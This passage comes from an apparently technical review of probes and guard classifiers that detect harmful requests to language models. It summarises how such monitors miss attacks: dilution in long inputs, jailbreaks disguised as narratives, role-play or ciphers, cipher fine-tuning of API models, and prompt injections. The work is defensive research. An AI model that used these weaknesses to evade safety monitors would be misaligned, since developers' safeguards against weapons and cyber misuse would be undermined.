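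Developers also have to decide when a probe should score a conversation. Kramár and colleagues scored whole inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag harm partway through. A developer who wants to stop a harmful answer before the user reads it needs a score while the model is still writing.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at Anthropic for this purpose. It is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and updates its score after each token, based on the whole exchange so far.

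This is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, but only one goes on to describe how to make a nerve agent. Ordinary training would label the opening tokens harmful in the nerve-agent exchange and harmless in the other. If such pairs were equally common, the probe would learn to score the opening at 0.5, even though it is harmless in both.

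Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they smoothed the scores during training. If $z_t$ is the probe's sum at token $t$, they used the mean over the last $m = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} z_{t-k}$$

A single high score then has little effect, as with the ten-token mean. The finished system uses an exponential moving average instead of this window because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

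Second, they changed how much each token contributes to the training loss. If $L_t$ is the cross-entropy loss at token $t$, with the label of the whole exchange, the total is

$$L = \sum_t w_t L_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The tokens with the highest smoothed scores get nearly all the weight. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how concentrated the weight is on those tokens.

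If an exchange has three scored positions with smoothed sums of −4, −4 and +3, their weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The loss depends on the label as follows.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked correctly, because it gave the harmful part a high score and the opening a low one. Equal weights would still produce a large loss from the opening, but the new weights produce almost none. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm, and the new weights triple the loss compared with equal weights. This weighting suits a live system, where one high score is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

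The team tested each change on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information. The classifiers had not trained on any of these red-teamers' work. The team set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. With both changes and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

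The researchers acknowledge that the 1.4% may be too low, because they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful. They also cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the experiment does not show how well the probe would work on the million-token prompts in the Gemini study. Longer exchanges also give this probe more chances of a false alarm, because any single high score triggers a refusal, although smoothing makes each false alarm less likely.

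### Text classifiers on long inputs

Dilution also affects guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They read the text itself instead of another model's activations. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of 13 guard models on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They removed any Wikipedia passage that guard models flagged as unsafe, then placed a short labelled example at different points in the remaining text. Each example appeared once among randomly chosen passages and once among the passages most similar to it.

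Average recall on unsafe examples fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The share of safe examples that the models labelled correctly fell by only 1.3 points on average. As with mean and attention pooling, longer inputs mainly caused the models to miss more unsafe examples.

Longer inputs might be harder simply because they are longer, so Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they repeated each unsafe example to fill an input of the same length, with no harmless text. Recall fell from 85% to 67.5%, a drop of about 18 points, compared with 51 in the main test. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the harmless text around the example. Limits on how much text the models can handle may explain some of the rest.

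The researchers also examined attention in six of the models. A guard model makes its decision at the last token of the input, and the share of that token's attention that went to the unsafe example fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs. Hiding everything except the example raised recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the input helped only when it preserved the harmful part. The cause resembles the failure of attention pooling in a probe, where many harmless tokens with small weights together outweigh a few harmful ones.

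Other kinds of filler gave similar results. On the same six models, recall fell by 41 points with real chat from WildChat, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia. These inputs are still artificial because the researchers assembled them from separate texts.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while that of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a larger model, fell only from 84% to 69%. Gemini models also varied widely on the much longer prompts of Kramár and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%, both slightly less than on short attacks. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks, compared with 11% of short ones. Language models that read the text directly can therefore still suffer from dilution, but some avoid it even at close to a million tokens.

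For weaker guard models, Chen and colleagues tried splitting the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if the model flagged any piece. They chose the piece size, or left the input whole, based on the input's length. The F1 score for unsafe examples, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 65% to 82% on average across six models. PolyGuard, which already performed fairly well, gained only two points.

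Splitting the input works like taking a maximum over windows, and it carries the same risk of false positives. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless inputs of that length. A developer who splits long inputs therefore needs a much stricter threshold for each piece than for a short message.

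## Requests in fictional, role-played or encoded form

A harmful request can also be written as a story, a role for the model to play, or encoded text. A probe may miss such a request because its form is unlike the training examples, or it may flag an ordinary crime novel because the plot involves poison. A heist scene that conveys tension is harmless, but a scene in which a character recites a working method helps the reader as much as a plain answer would. Researchers have measured missed requests in some detail but have hardly measured false alarms on fiction.

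### Transformed prompts and narratives

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-attack probes on two sets of disguised requests that were absent from training. They made the first set, of 17,108 prompts, by applying publicly known jailbreak transformations to roughly 900 attack requests. For the second, of 431 prompts, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack requests as narratives. The table shows the percentage of attacks the probes missed in each form and the percentage of harmless security questions they flagged.

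| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Transformed attacks missed | Narratives missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 10.1 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Rolling attention, highest single tokens | 8.1 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
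| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 6.7 |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed 70.5% of the transformed prompts, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. The transformations may add text that dilutes the average, as long documents do. The linear probe's token scores are probably not the cause, because the moving-average probe is trained the same way and missed 3%.

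Several probes caught more of the transformed attacks than of the plain ones, even though the requests were the same. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain attacks and 2.4% of the transformed ones, so it may be reacting partly to the odd form of the text. Harmless requests put through the same transformations would show how much the form contributes, but the test set contains none.

Narratives were much harder. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89. Flash judged only the prompt and caught at least 94 of the narratives the probe missed, so those were recognisable from the text alone. The probe had been trained on almost 2,000 short attacks and no narratives, and it may have learned the phrasing of direct requests, as Wang and colleagues' probes seem to have done.

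The 42.5% miss rate is for one probe at one threshold. Pooling by the highest single tokens lowered the miss rate to 23%, close to Flash's, but flagged more harmless security questions (19 of about 149, up from 10). AlphaEvolve's design missed fewer attacks and flagged fewer harmless questions than the selected probe. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the threshold, the selected probe missed 69.6% of narratives, and its false positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

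### Whether the narratives were still harmful

Turning a request into a story can remove the harm. If Gemini had turned a request for malware into a hacker story with no technical content, a probe would be right to let it through. The researchers therefore gave each story to Gemini and its original request to an unreleased version of Gemini without safety training, then had a language model compare the two answers. A story could count as a successful attack only if its answer was at least as harmful as the answer to the original request.

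This check can still leave wrong labels, because the judging model can be wrong and a model can give a harmful answer to a prompt that did not clearly ask for one. The paper includes the check in its definition of a successful attack, but does not make clear whether every test narrative passed it. That definition also required the narrative to get past a monitor. If the team chose the test prompts this way, they are harder to detect than typical narratives, and the miss rates are too high for narratives in general. Kramár and colleagues suspect wrong labels explain some of the errors on the transformed prompts, but still believe all their classifiers are far from solving the task.

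### The decoding argument

Encoded requests raise a different problem, because a text classifier that cannot decode a message has little evidence of whether it is harmful. A probe may do better, since the model must decode the request to give a useful answer, and the decoded meaning may then appear in its activations. If the model cannot decode the request, the probe will probably miss it, but the model cannot give the harmful answer either.

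A probe trained on plain text might not detect an encoded request even when the model decodes it, because the activations may represent the decoded request differently from a plain one, or at different layers and tokens.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B with five ciphers that the original model could not read. A probe's AUC on the encoded inputs was about 0.60. After fine-tuning (further training) taught the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached 0.989 without being retrained, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

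A probe that reacted only to strange characters should have done about equally well both times, so the rise suggests that this probe detected something the model had learned to extract from the text. But if the harmless examples were in plain text, the rise could also have occurred because fine-tuning on harmful exchanges in a cipher made everything in that cipher look harmful.

### Seven ciphers on a fine-tuned model

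Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and a customer can misuse this to make the model answer harmful requests in a cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compares a probe with other monitors for this misuse. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on seven ciphers. They trained one linear probe on last-token activations from several of these copies and from copies fine-tuned for harmless purposes.

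They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, a prompted Claude model, and the fine-tuned Llama model prompted to judge its own input. The table gives the percentage of harmful encoded prompts each one flagged.

| Cipher | In the probe's training data? | Probe | Claude | Fine-tuned Llama | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution, two versions | yes | 100 | 100 | 99.7–99.8 | 0 |
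| Letter substitution, third version | related ciphers only | 96.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Characters as numbers | yes | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid cipher | no | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Message hidden in verse, version 1 | yes | 100 | 45.8 | 87.4 | 0 |
| Message hidden in verse, version 2 | related cipher only | 99.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 0.2 |

The probe far outperformed the moderation tool on every cipher, but it clearly beat Claude only on the two verse ciphers, which look like ordinary text. Claude did slightly better than the probe on the third letter-substitution cipher and the grid cipher.

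The visibly encoded prompts were an easy test for Claude, which had been warned about encoded content and instructed to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. It could have scored 100% on these prompts by flagging every encoded message, because the researchers tested no harmless ones.

The lack of harmless encoded messages also makes the probe's results hard to interpret. In its training data, all the encoded prompts were harmful, and the harmless prompts came from copies of the model that had not learned a cipher. The probe could have learned to recognise encoded text, or the copies that could read it, instead of harm. Youstra and colleagues found that training on plain text alone was not enough, and that adding a single family of ciphers raised accuracy sharply. They take this as a sign that the probe learned a representation of harm that does not depend on the cipher, but a probe that had learned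 to detect ciphers would improve in the same way.

They also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. Each of the first 100 directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. They conclude that harm occupies many directions. But encoded and plain prompts probably differ in many directions too, so this result does not rule out the simpler explanation.

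He and colleagues' probe worked on encoded text without any training examples from the fine-tuned model, which seems to conflict with the finding that training on plain text was not enough. One study reports AUC and the other reports accuracy at a fixed threshold. A cipher that shifted all scores together could lower accuracy without changing AUC, which could explain part of the difference. The probes also differ, since He and colleagues' probe reads every layer and the whole exchange, and one of its training sets consisted of attacks that already used some form of disguise.

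Youstra and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B reasoned poorly in a cipher, and that larger models lost less of their ability. Detection still worked on the 8B model in He and colleagues' study. A model may therefore represent enough of a request's meaning for a probe to detect it, even when the model can't reason well about the answer.

### Meaning that appears only in the answer

A model can start answering before it has finished decoding a request, so the harmful meaning may appear only in the activations of the answer. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's safeguards, some disguised requests often became detectable only after the model had begun to respond. Some answers were also hard to interpret without the request, so checking the answer alone was not enough.

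Their solution was to monitor the whole exchange. The classifier judges the request first, then keeps judging the exchange as the answer grows. Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in this system in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system that checked requests and answers separately. (A serious weakness was an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.)

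The new rate is about half the old one, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses, so finding two could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models. Both used fine-tuned language models as classifiers, and switching to whole exchanges increased the computation those classifiers needed by half. A probe would avoid most of that increase.

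Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the request, so their results do not show how many of the missed narratives a probe would catch once Gemini began to answer.

### False alarms on ordinary fiction

None of the studies discussed here reports a false positive rate for harmless fiction or role-play from real users. Kramár and colleagues used coding requests and questions about security as their harmless test prompts, while Youstra and colleagues used general instructions, protein questions and exam questions.

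Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system on a month of live traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05%, but they give no separate figure for stories. If harmless fiction made up a hypothetical 5% of that traffic, the system would have refused at most 1% of the fiction. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for the probe alone, because it sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and that 5.5% could have included all of the fiction.

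The closest evidence comes from harmless WildChat questions about chemistry, a sensitive subject. He and colleagues tested how well probes separate chemical-weapons attacks from 895 of these questions and from 974 WildChat prompts on other subjects. They averaged recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The table shows the average recall (%) of their probe and of one trained with Cunningham and colleagues' method.

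| Model | Other subjects, earlier method | Other subjects, new method | Chemistry, earlier method | Chemistry, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 | 87.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 86.8 | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.7 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 76.8 |

Average recall was 12 to 20 points lower against the chemistry questions because more of them scored as high as real attacks. A thriller about a nerve agent uses some of the same vocabulary, so it may also score high, though stories differ from chemistry questions in many other ways.

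The new method is meant to reduce false alarms from isolated words. During training, it averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one alarming passage counts for less. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless examples. Average recall against the chemistry questions rose by 4 to 8 points. However, neighbouring windows overlap, so a single token with a very high score can still raise all eight. He and colleagues report that the probe still performs worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, particularly long ones. A novel with repeated scenes in a weapons laboratory could cause the same problem.

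## One harmfulness direction or a probe for each domain

A plainly worded request can still be unfamiliar to a probe if it concerns a kind of harm missing from the training data. Whether a probe trained on hacking and weapons will also catch fraud depends on how the language model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in each of these domains.

### The two hypotheses

For a domain $d$, let $v_d$ be the average activation of harmful requests minus the average activation of harmless requests on similar subjects. On the one-direction hypothesis, these differences point the same way in every domain:

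$$v_d \approx c_d\,u, \qquad c_d > 0$$

Here $u$ is a single direction and $c_d$ is a number that can vary by domain, so a probe that learns $u$ from some domains also works on the others. Under the many-direction hypothesis, each $v_d$ has its own direction. A general probe's direction is then a compromise between them, and the probe may respond weakly, or not at all, to a domain outside its training data.

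In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Harmless requests of every kind lie at (0, 0), harmful hacking requests at (3, 1) and harmful weapons requests at (1, 3). A support vector machine trained on these two domains flags any request with $x + y > 2$.

| Requests | Position | $x + y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | not flagged |
| Harmful, hacking | (3, 1) | 4 | flagged |
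| Harmful, weapons | (1, 3) | 4 | flagged |
| Harmful, fraud, if it lies between the trained domains | (2, 2) | 4 | flagged |
| Harmful, fraud, if it has its own direction | (2, −2) | 0 | missed |

In the last row, fraud scores the same as harmless requests, so no threshold can separate them. Adding fraud to the training data moves the boundary to $5x + y = 4$, and the probe then classifies all three domains correctly. A general probe can therefore work even if the directions differ, as long as it is trained on every domain. But the distance from the boundary to the nearest example falls from 1.41 to 0.78, which leaves less room for requests that vary around these points.

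With more domains, the outcome depends on how similar the directions are. Suppose a probe's weights follow the average of $k$ domain directions, which all have the same length and the same cosine $\rho$ with one another. The cosine between the probe and a domain's own direction is then

$$\text{trained domain: } \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{new domain: } \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

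For ten training domains, this gives:

| Cosine between any two domains | Probe and a trained domain | Probe and a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If harmless activations vary equally in all directions, a cosine of 0.75 means the general probe achieves three quarters of the separation of a probe built for that domain. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, and a trained probe can take advantage of this, so the table is only a rough guide.

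### Comparing categories of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, report what looks like strong evidence for a single harmfulness direction. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams and racial hate. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' 55 weight vectors. If the vectors are equally long, the cosine between two probes is typically about 0.95.

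The experiment's design alone could have produced this result. Every probe used only ten harmful questions from the CatQA dataset, with ten Alpaca instructions as the harmless baseline, so any difference between CatQA and Alpaca would appear in all 55 probes. The probes' highest-scoring words suggest this problem. Nine of the top ten words for the weapons probe at one layer were also in the top ten for the data theft probe at another, and they included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When Shah and colleagues combined the probes to separate HarmBench from school maths problems, accuracy averaged 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

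Zhao and colleagues found more variation when they averaged activations within each of CatQA's 11 broad categories. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' directions. They then pushed the activations for harmful requests in this category against different harmfulness directions, to see whether the model would stop judging the requests harmful. It did so for 100% of requests with either the category's own direction or the one for adult content, 52% with the average of all categories, and 32% with the direction for political campaigning. Averaging therefore lost about half the effect, though this is one category on one model, and changing a model's answer is a different task from detecting a harmful request.

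The category directions were more alike in Llama 2 than in Llama 3 or Qwen2. The Llama 2 version of Latent Guard, trained without examples from OpenAI's moderation set, caught between 80% and 94% of harmful texts in each of that set's categories, far more than the other two versions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the similar directions helped it to generalise. But the same detector flagged 65% of safe prompts in ToxicChat, so it may flag most texts, whether or not they are harmful.

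Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, removed much of the difference in style between harmful and harmless prompts. They wrote matched pairs such as a request to code a virus that deletes files and a request to code a tool that backs them up, with 100 pairs for each of the 11 categories. From pairs covering all categories, they also computed a general harmfulness direction $\hat v_g$ of length one. They then subtracted it from each category's direction:

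$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

The residual $r_c$ is the part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in that category that the general direction does not account for. If one direction represented all harm, adding a residual to a harmless request should change only the subject the model identifies. To test this, the researchers added each residual and asked the model whether the request could cause harm.

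Some residuals made harmless requests appear harmful. In all three models, the effect was largest for hate, harassment and violence, and for adult content. On Qwen2.5, the hate residual added 61 percentage points to the share of requests judged harmful. Residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The other five categories, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

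These results support a mix of the two hypotheses, in which all domains share a direction and some also have an extra component. A general probe might then transfer well to malware or fraud and less well to hate or sexual content. This prediction is tentative because Park and colleagues changed activations and did not test detectors. They also found that most residuals moved activations in later layers towards the general direction, so a general probe at a later layer may detect some of the harmful content it would miss at an earlier one.

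The categories mix different ideas of harm. CatQA includes tailored financial advice as a category, and one of the study's harmful prompts asks for a plan to put all of someone's savings into one meme stock. Whether a chatbot should help with that is a policy question, and there is little reason to expect such a request to resemble one for a weapon.

### Evidence about refusal

The best-known claim about a single direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Removing one direction from chat models' activations made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

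*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later used optimisation to find several directions that control refusal independently. It also found cones, regions of activation space where every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete or impossible requests. On Gemma 2, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, yet pushing activations along any of them increased refusals in much the same way.

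A model can refuse weapons requests and hate speech through the same mechanism while representing the reasons separately, so similar refusal directions don't show whether a harm probe will transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the refusal direction for the hate category had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, while the average for harmfulness directions was 0.6.

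*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing the weights a model used to produce one kind of harmful answer also greatly reduced other kinds. Models may therefore use some of the same weights to write different kinds of harmful answers. But a probe that reads requests depends on how the model represents the request, so this result calls for similar caution.

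### Transfer to a new source

David and Fomin tested transfer without training a probe. They averaged the difference between malicious and harmless activations over all but one attack dataset, then used the resulting direction to rank the left-out dataset's attacks against harmless prompts. For comparison, the last column gives the average AUC of their trained probes on left-out datasets.

| Model | Average direction, no suffix | Average direction, with a suffix | Trained probe, no suffix |
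|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | little change | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.96 | little change | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.74 | about 0.93 | 0.92 |

On Llama and Qwen, the average direction worked slightly better than a trained probe, as the one-direction hypothesis would predict. On Gemma, the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding a suffix that asked the model to classify the message raised the cosine to 0.90. AUC rose to about 0.93 with any suffix, even an unrelated one, so the improvement in AUC does not depend on asking for a classification.

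Gemma's trained probe did well without a suffix, but the average direction did not. Average directions include differences in subject and style between datasets, which a trained probe can give less weight. A trained probe may therefore still transfer when two average directions have a low cosine similarity. The sources in this test were also attack datasets, several of them collections of jailbreaks or prompt injections, so the results are weak evidence about transfer from fraud to weapons.

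### When harm depends on a product's rules

A general probe failed much more clearly on privacy violations. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) studied AI agents that hold personal information and may share each item only with certain people. For example, an agent might give an insurance representative policy details but not a diagnosis meant for the patient's doctor. The researchers trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 2,000 harmless prompts. On the insurance requests, its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer of GPT-OSS-20B and was close to chance at several.

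Probes trained on the insurance requests themselves were close to 100% accurate at nearly all layers. That was an easier test, because the same prompt could appear in both splits. The 16,000 examples combined about 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles, and each combination appeared in only one split.

Das and Fioretto also compared the direction for insurance with one for a scheduling assistant and found an average cosine of about zero. They conclude that no universal harmfulness concept exists, but their results also fit a narrower explanation. They built an insurance probe by combining probes that each detected questions about one sensitive attribute, and it reached 98% accuracy at its best layer. This suggests that the privacy direction may mostly represent forbidden subjects, which differ between insurance and scheduling. Under either explanation, a probe trained on openly harmful requests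 cannot learn which details a particular product may disclose.

### The domains developers chose

The probes that companies have described in most detail each cover one domain. Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, and the probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 as it generates responses. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic developed six new probes for cybersecurity alone, rather than one for the whole domain.

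These choices are weak evidence for the many-direction hypothesis. A company may cover only cyber-attacks and weapons because they could do the most damage, or because it can write a clearer policy for them than for harm in general.

Research on complete sets of probes is at an earlier stage. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes a system that gives each request a separate risk score for every policy, but the classifier in its pipeline only sorts prompts into harmful and benign. Das and Fioretto suggest one probe for each kind of misbehaviour, but leave this to future work. They had tested a single probe on conversations that split many kinds of harmful request into innocent-looking steps. Its best accuracy was still above 90%, though the training and test conversations came from the same benchmark.

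### False positives and gaps

Separate probes let a developer set a different threshold for each domain. A developer might accept many false alarms to catch requests about nerve agents but very few to catch copyright violations. The developer can also retrain one probe after a policy change without altering the rest. Reviewers can see from each flag which policy may apply. Running several probes adds very little computation.

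The main drawback of using a probe for each domain is that false positives accumulate, as they do when a guard model checks a long input in pieces. If any one probe can flag a request and the probes' errors are independent, ten probes with a 1% false positive rate each would flag 9.6% of harmless requests, and 55 probes, the number Shah and colleagues trained, would flag 42%. Real errors overlap, so the true rates would be lower. A developer with ten probes could guarantee a total rate of at most 1% by limiting each probe to 0.1%, but each probe would then catch fewer harmful requests.

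Whether ten narrow probes do better than one general probe depends on how similar their directions are. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each narrow probe scores its own domain's harmful requests 3.75 higher on average. With a false positive rate of 0.1% each, or about 1% in total, the narrow probes catch about 75% of the harmful requests in their domains. If the domains' directions have cosines of 0.6 with one another, the general probe keeps 0.8 of that separation, or 3.0, and also catches 75% at a 1% false positive rate. If the directions are at right angles, its separation falls to 1.2 and it catches only 13%. This calculation slightly understates the narrow probes' performance because it ignores overlap between their false positives and any harmful requests that another domain's probe would catch.

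A set of narrow probes can also miss harmful requests outside its domains. A developer with probes for hacking and chemical weapons has no probe for fraud, while a general probe might catch some of it through a shared direction. Under the same assumptions, with cosines of 0.6, the general probe would catch about 69% of harmful requests in a domain it had never seen. Narrow probes can also miss requests that combine domains. A plan to sabotage a chemical plant's control software involves both hacking and dangerous chemicals, but it may not resemble either probe's training examples closely enough to reach that probe's threshold.

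## Comparisons with fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

A developer whose probe misses some kinds of harmful request can retrain it or use another kind of classifier. One alternative is a separate language model fine-tuned to label text, such as the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested on long inputs. Another is a judge, a general language model given written instructions along with the input.

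| | Reads | Learns from labelled examples | Threshold | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probe | activations of the model in use | yes | adjustable | almost none |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | text | yes | adjustable | a second model |
| Judge | text and instructions | no | usually none, answers yes or no | a second model, often a large one |

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per activation, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

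### Matching the false positive rate

Recall means little without the false positive rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested two classifiers fine-tuned on prompt injections. One, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of plain harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so no product could use it. The other, from Protect AI, flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the harmful requests.

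A fair comparison sets the thresholds so that both classifiers flag the same share of the same harmless inputs. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold, so the researcher has to set the probe's threshold to match the judge's false positive rate. Fomin did this for three text classifiers: LlamaGuard 3, a guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters; PromptGuard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injections; and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as a judge. The probe used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and was always tested on datasets left out of its training. The table gives recall in %.

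| False positive rate | Classifier | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, code and tables | Injections in tool outputs | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard 3 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
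| 4.4% | Llama judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

LlamaGuard caught almost all of the plain harmful requests, while the probe missed more than a third. Raising the probe's false positive rate to 3.7% increased its recall to only 64.7%. The judge, which used the same Llama model as the probe, also did much better on these requests, so the model could correctly classify many harmful requests that the probe missed.

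The probe did far better than LlamaGuard and the judge on injections. Much of its lead over LlamaGuard is probably because it was trained on other injection datasets, while Meta designed LlamaGuard to moderate conversations. The table has gaps because LlamaGuard and PromptGuard cannot represent the tool descriptions in one dataset.

At a strict threshold, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of the injections in emails, code and tables, compared with 20.5% for the probe, which was ahead only on plain harmful requests. Fomin nevertheless writes that the probe leads all three classifiers on injections at matched false positive rates. PromptGuard's perfect score on password extraction may come from detecting the system message that all of those prompts share.

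Fomin matched the false positive rates using the left-out harmless datasets. This favours the probe, and a developer facing new traffic could not do it. But all of the datasets are public, so the guard models may have been trained on some of them, which would favour the guard models.

### The wording of a judge's instructions

The judge's 7.1% recall on injections comes from one set of instructions. Fomin also tried others on a sample of 10,054 prompts containing injections and harmless text.

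| Classifier | Injections caught (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, asked for a safe or unsafe label | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge, told about injections in data | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge, given three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 68.2 | 3.4 |

With the same model and inputs, recall ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the prompt. Much of the highest figure reflects a general tendency to flag, since the "security analyst" judge also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails and 41% of the ordinary instructions in OpenOrca. But mentioning injections in the prompt raised recall and lowered the false positive rate, so better wording can also make a judge more accurate. A fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but on attacks the model ran out of space before giving a label.

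Kramár and colleagues found less room for improvement with Gemini. They tried nine prompts on short cyber-attack requests and ordinary traffic, and none beat their original prompt on both misses and false positives. The prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Larger models may depend less on wording, but these inputs were also easier than hidden instructions. A comparison that uses one untested prompt can underestimate how well a judge can perform.

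### Probes and prompted Gemini models

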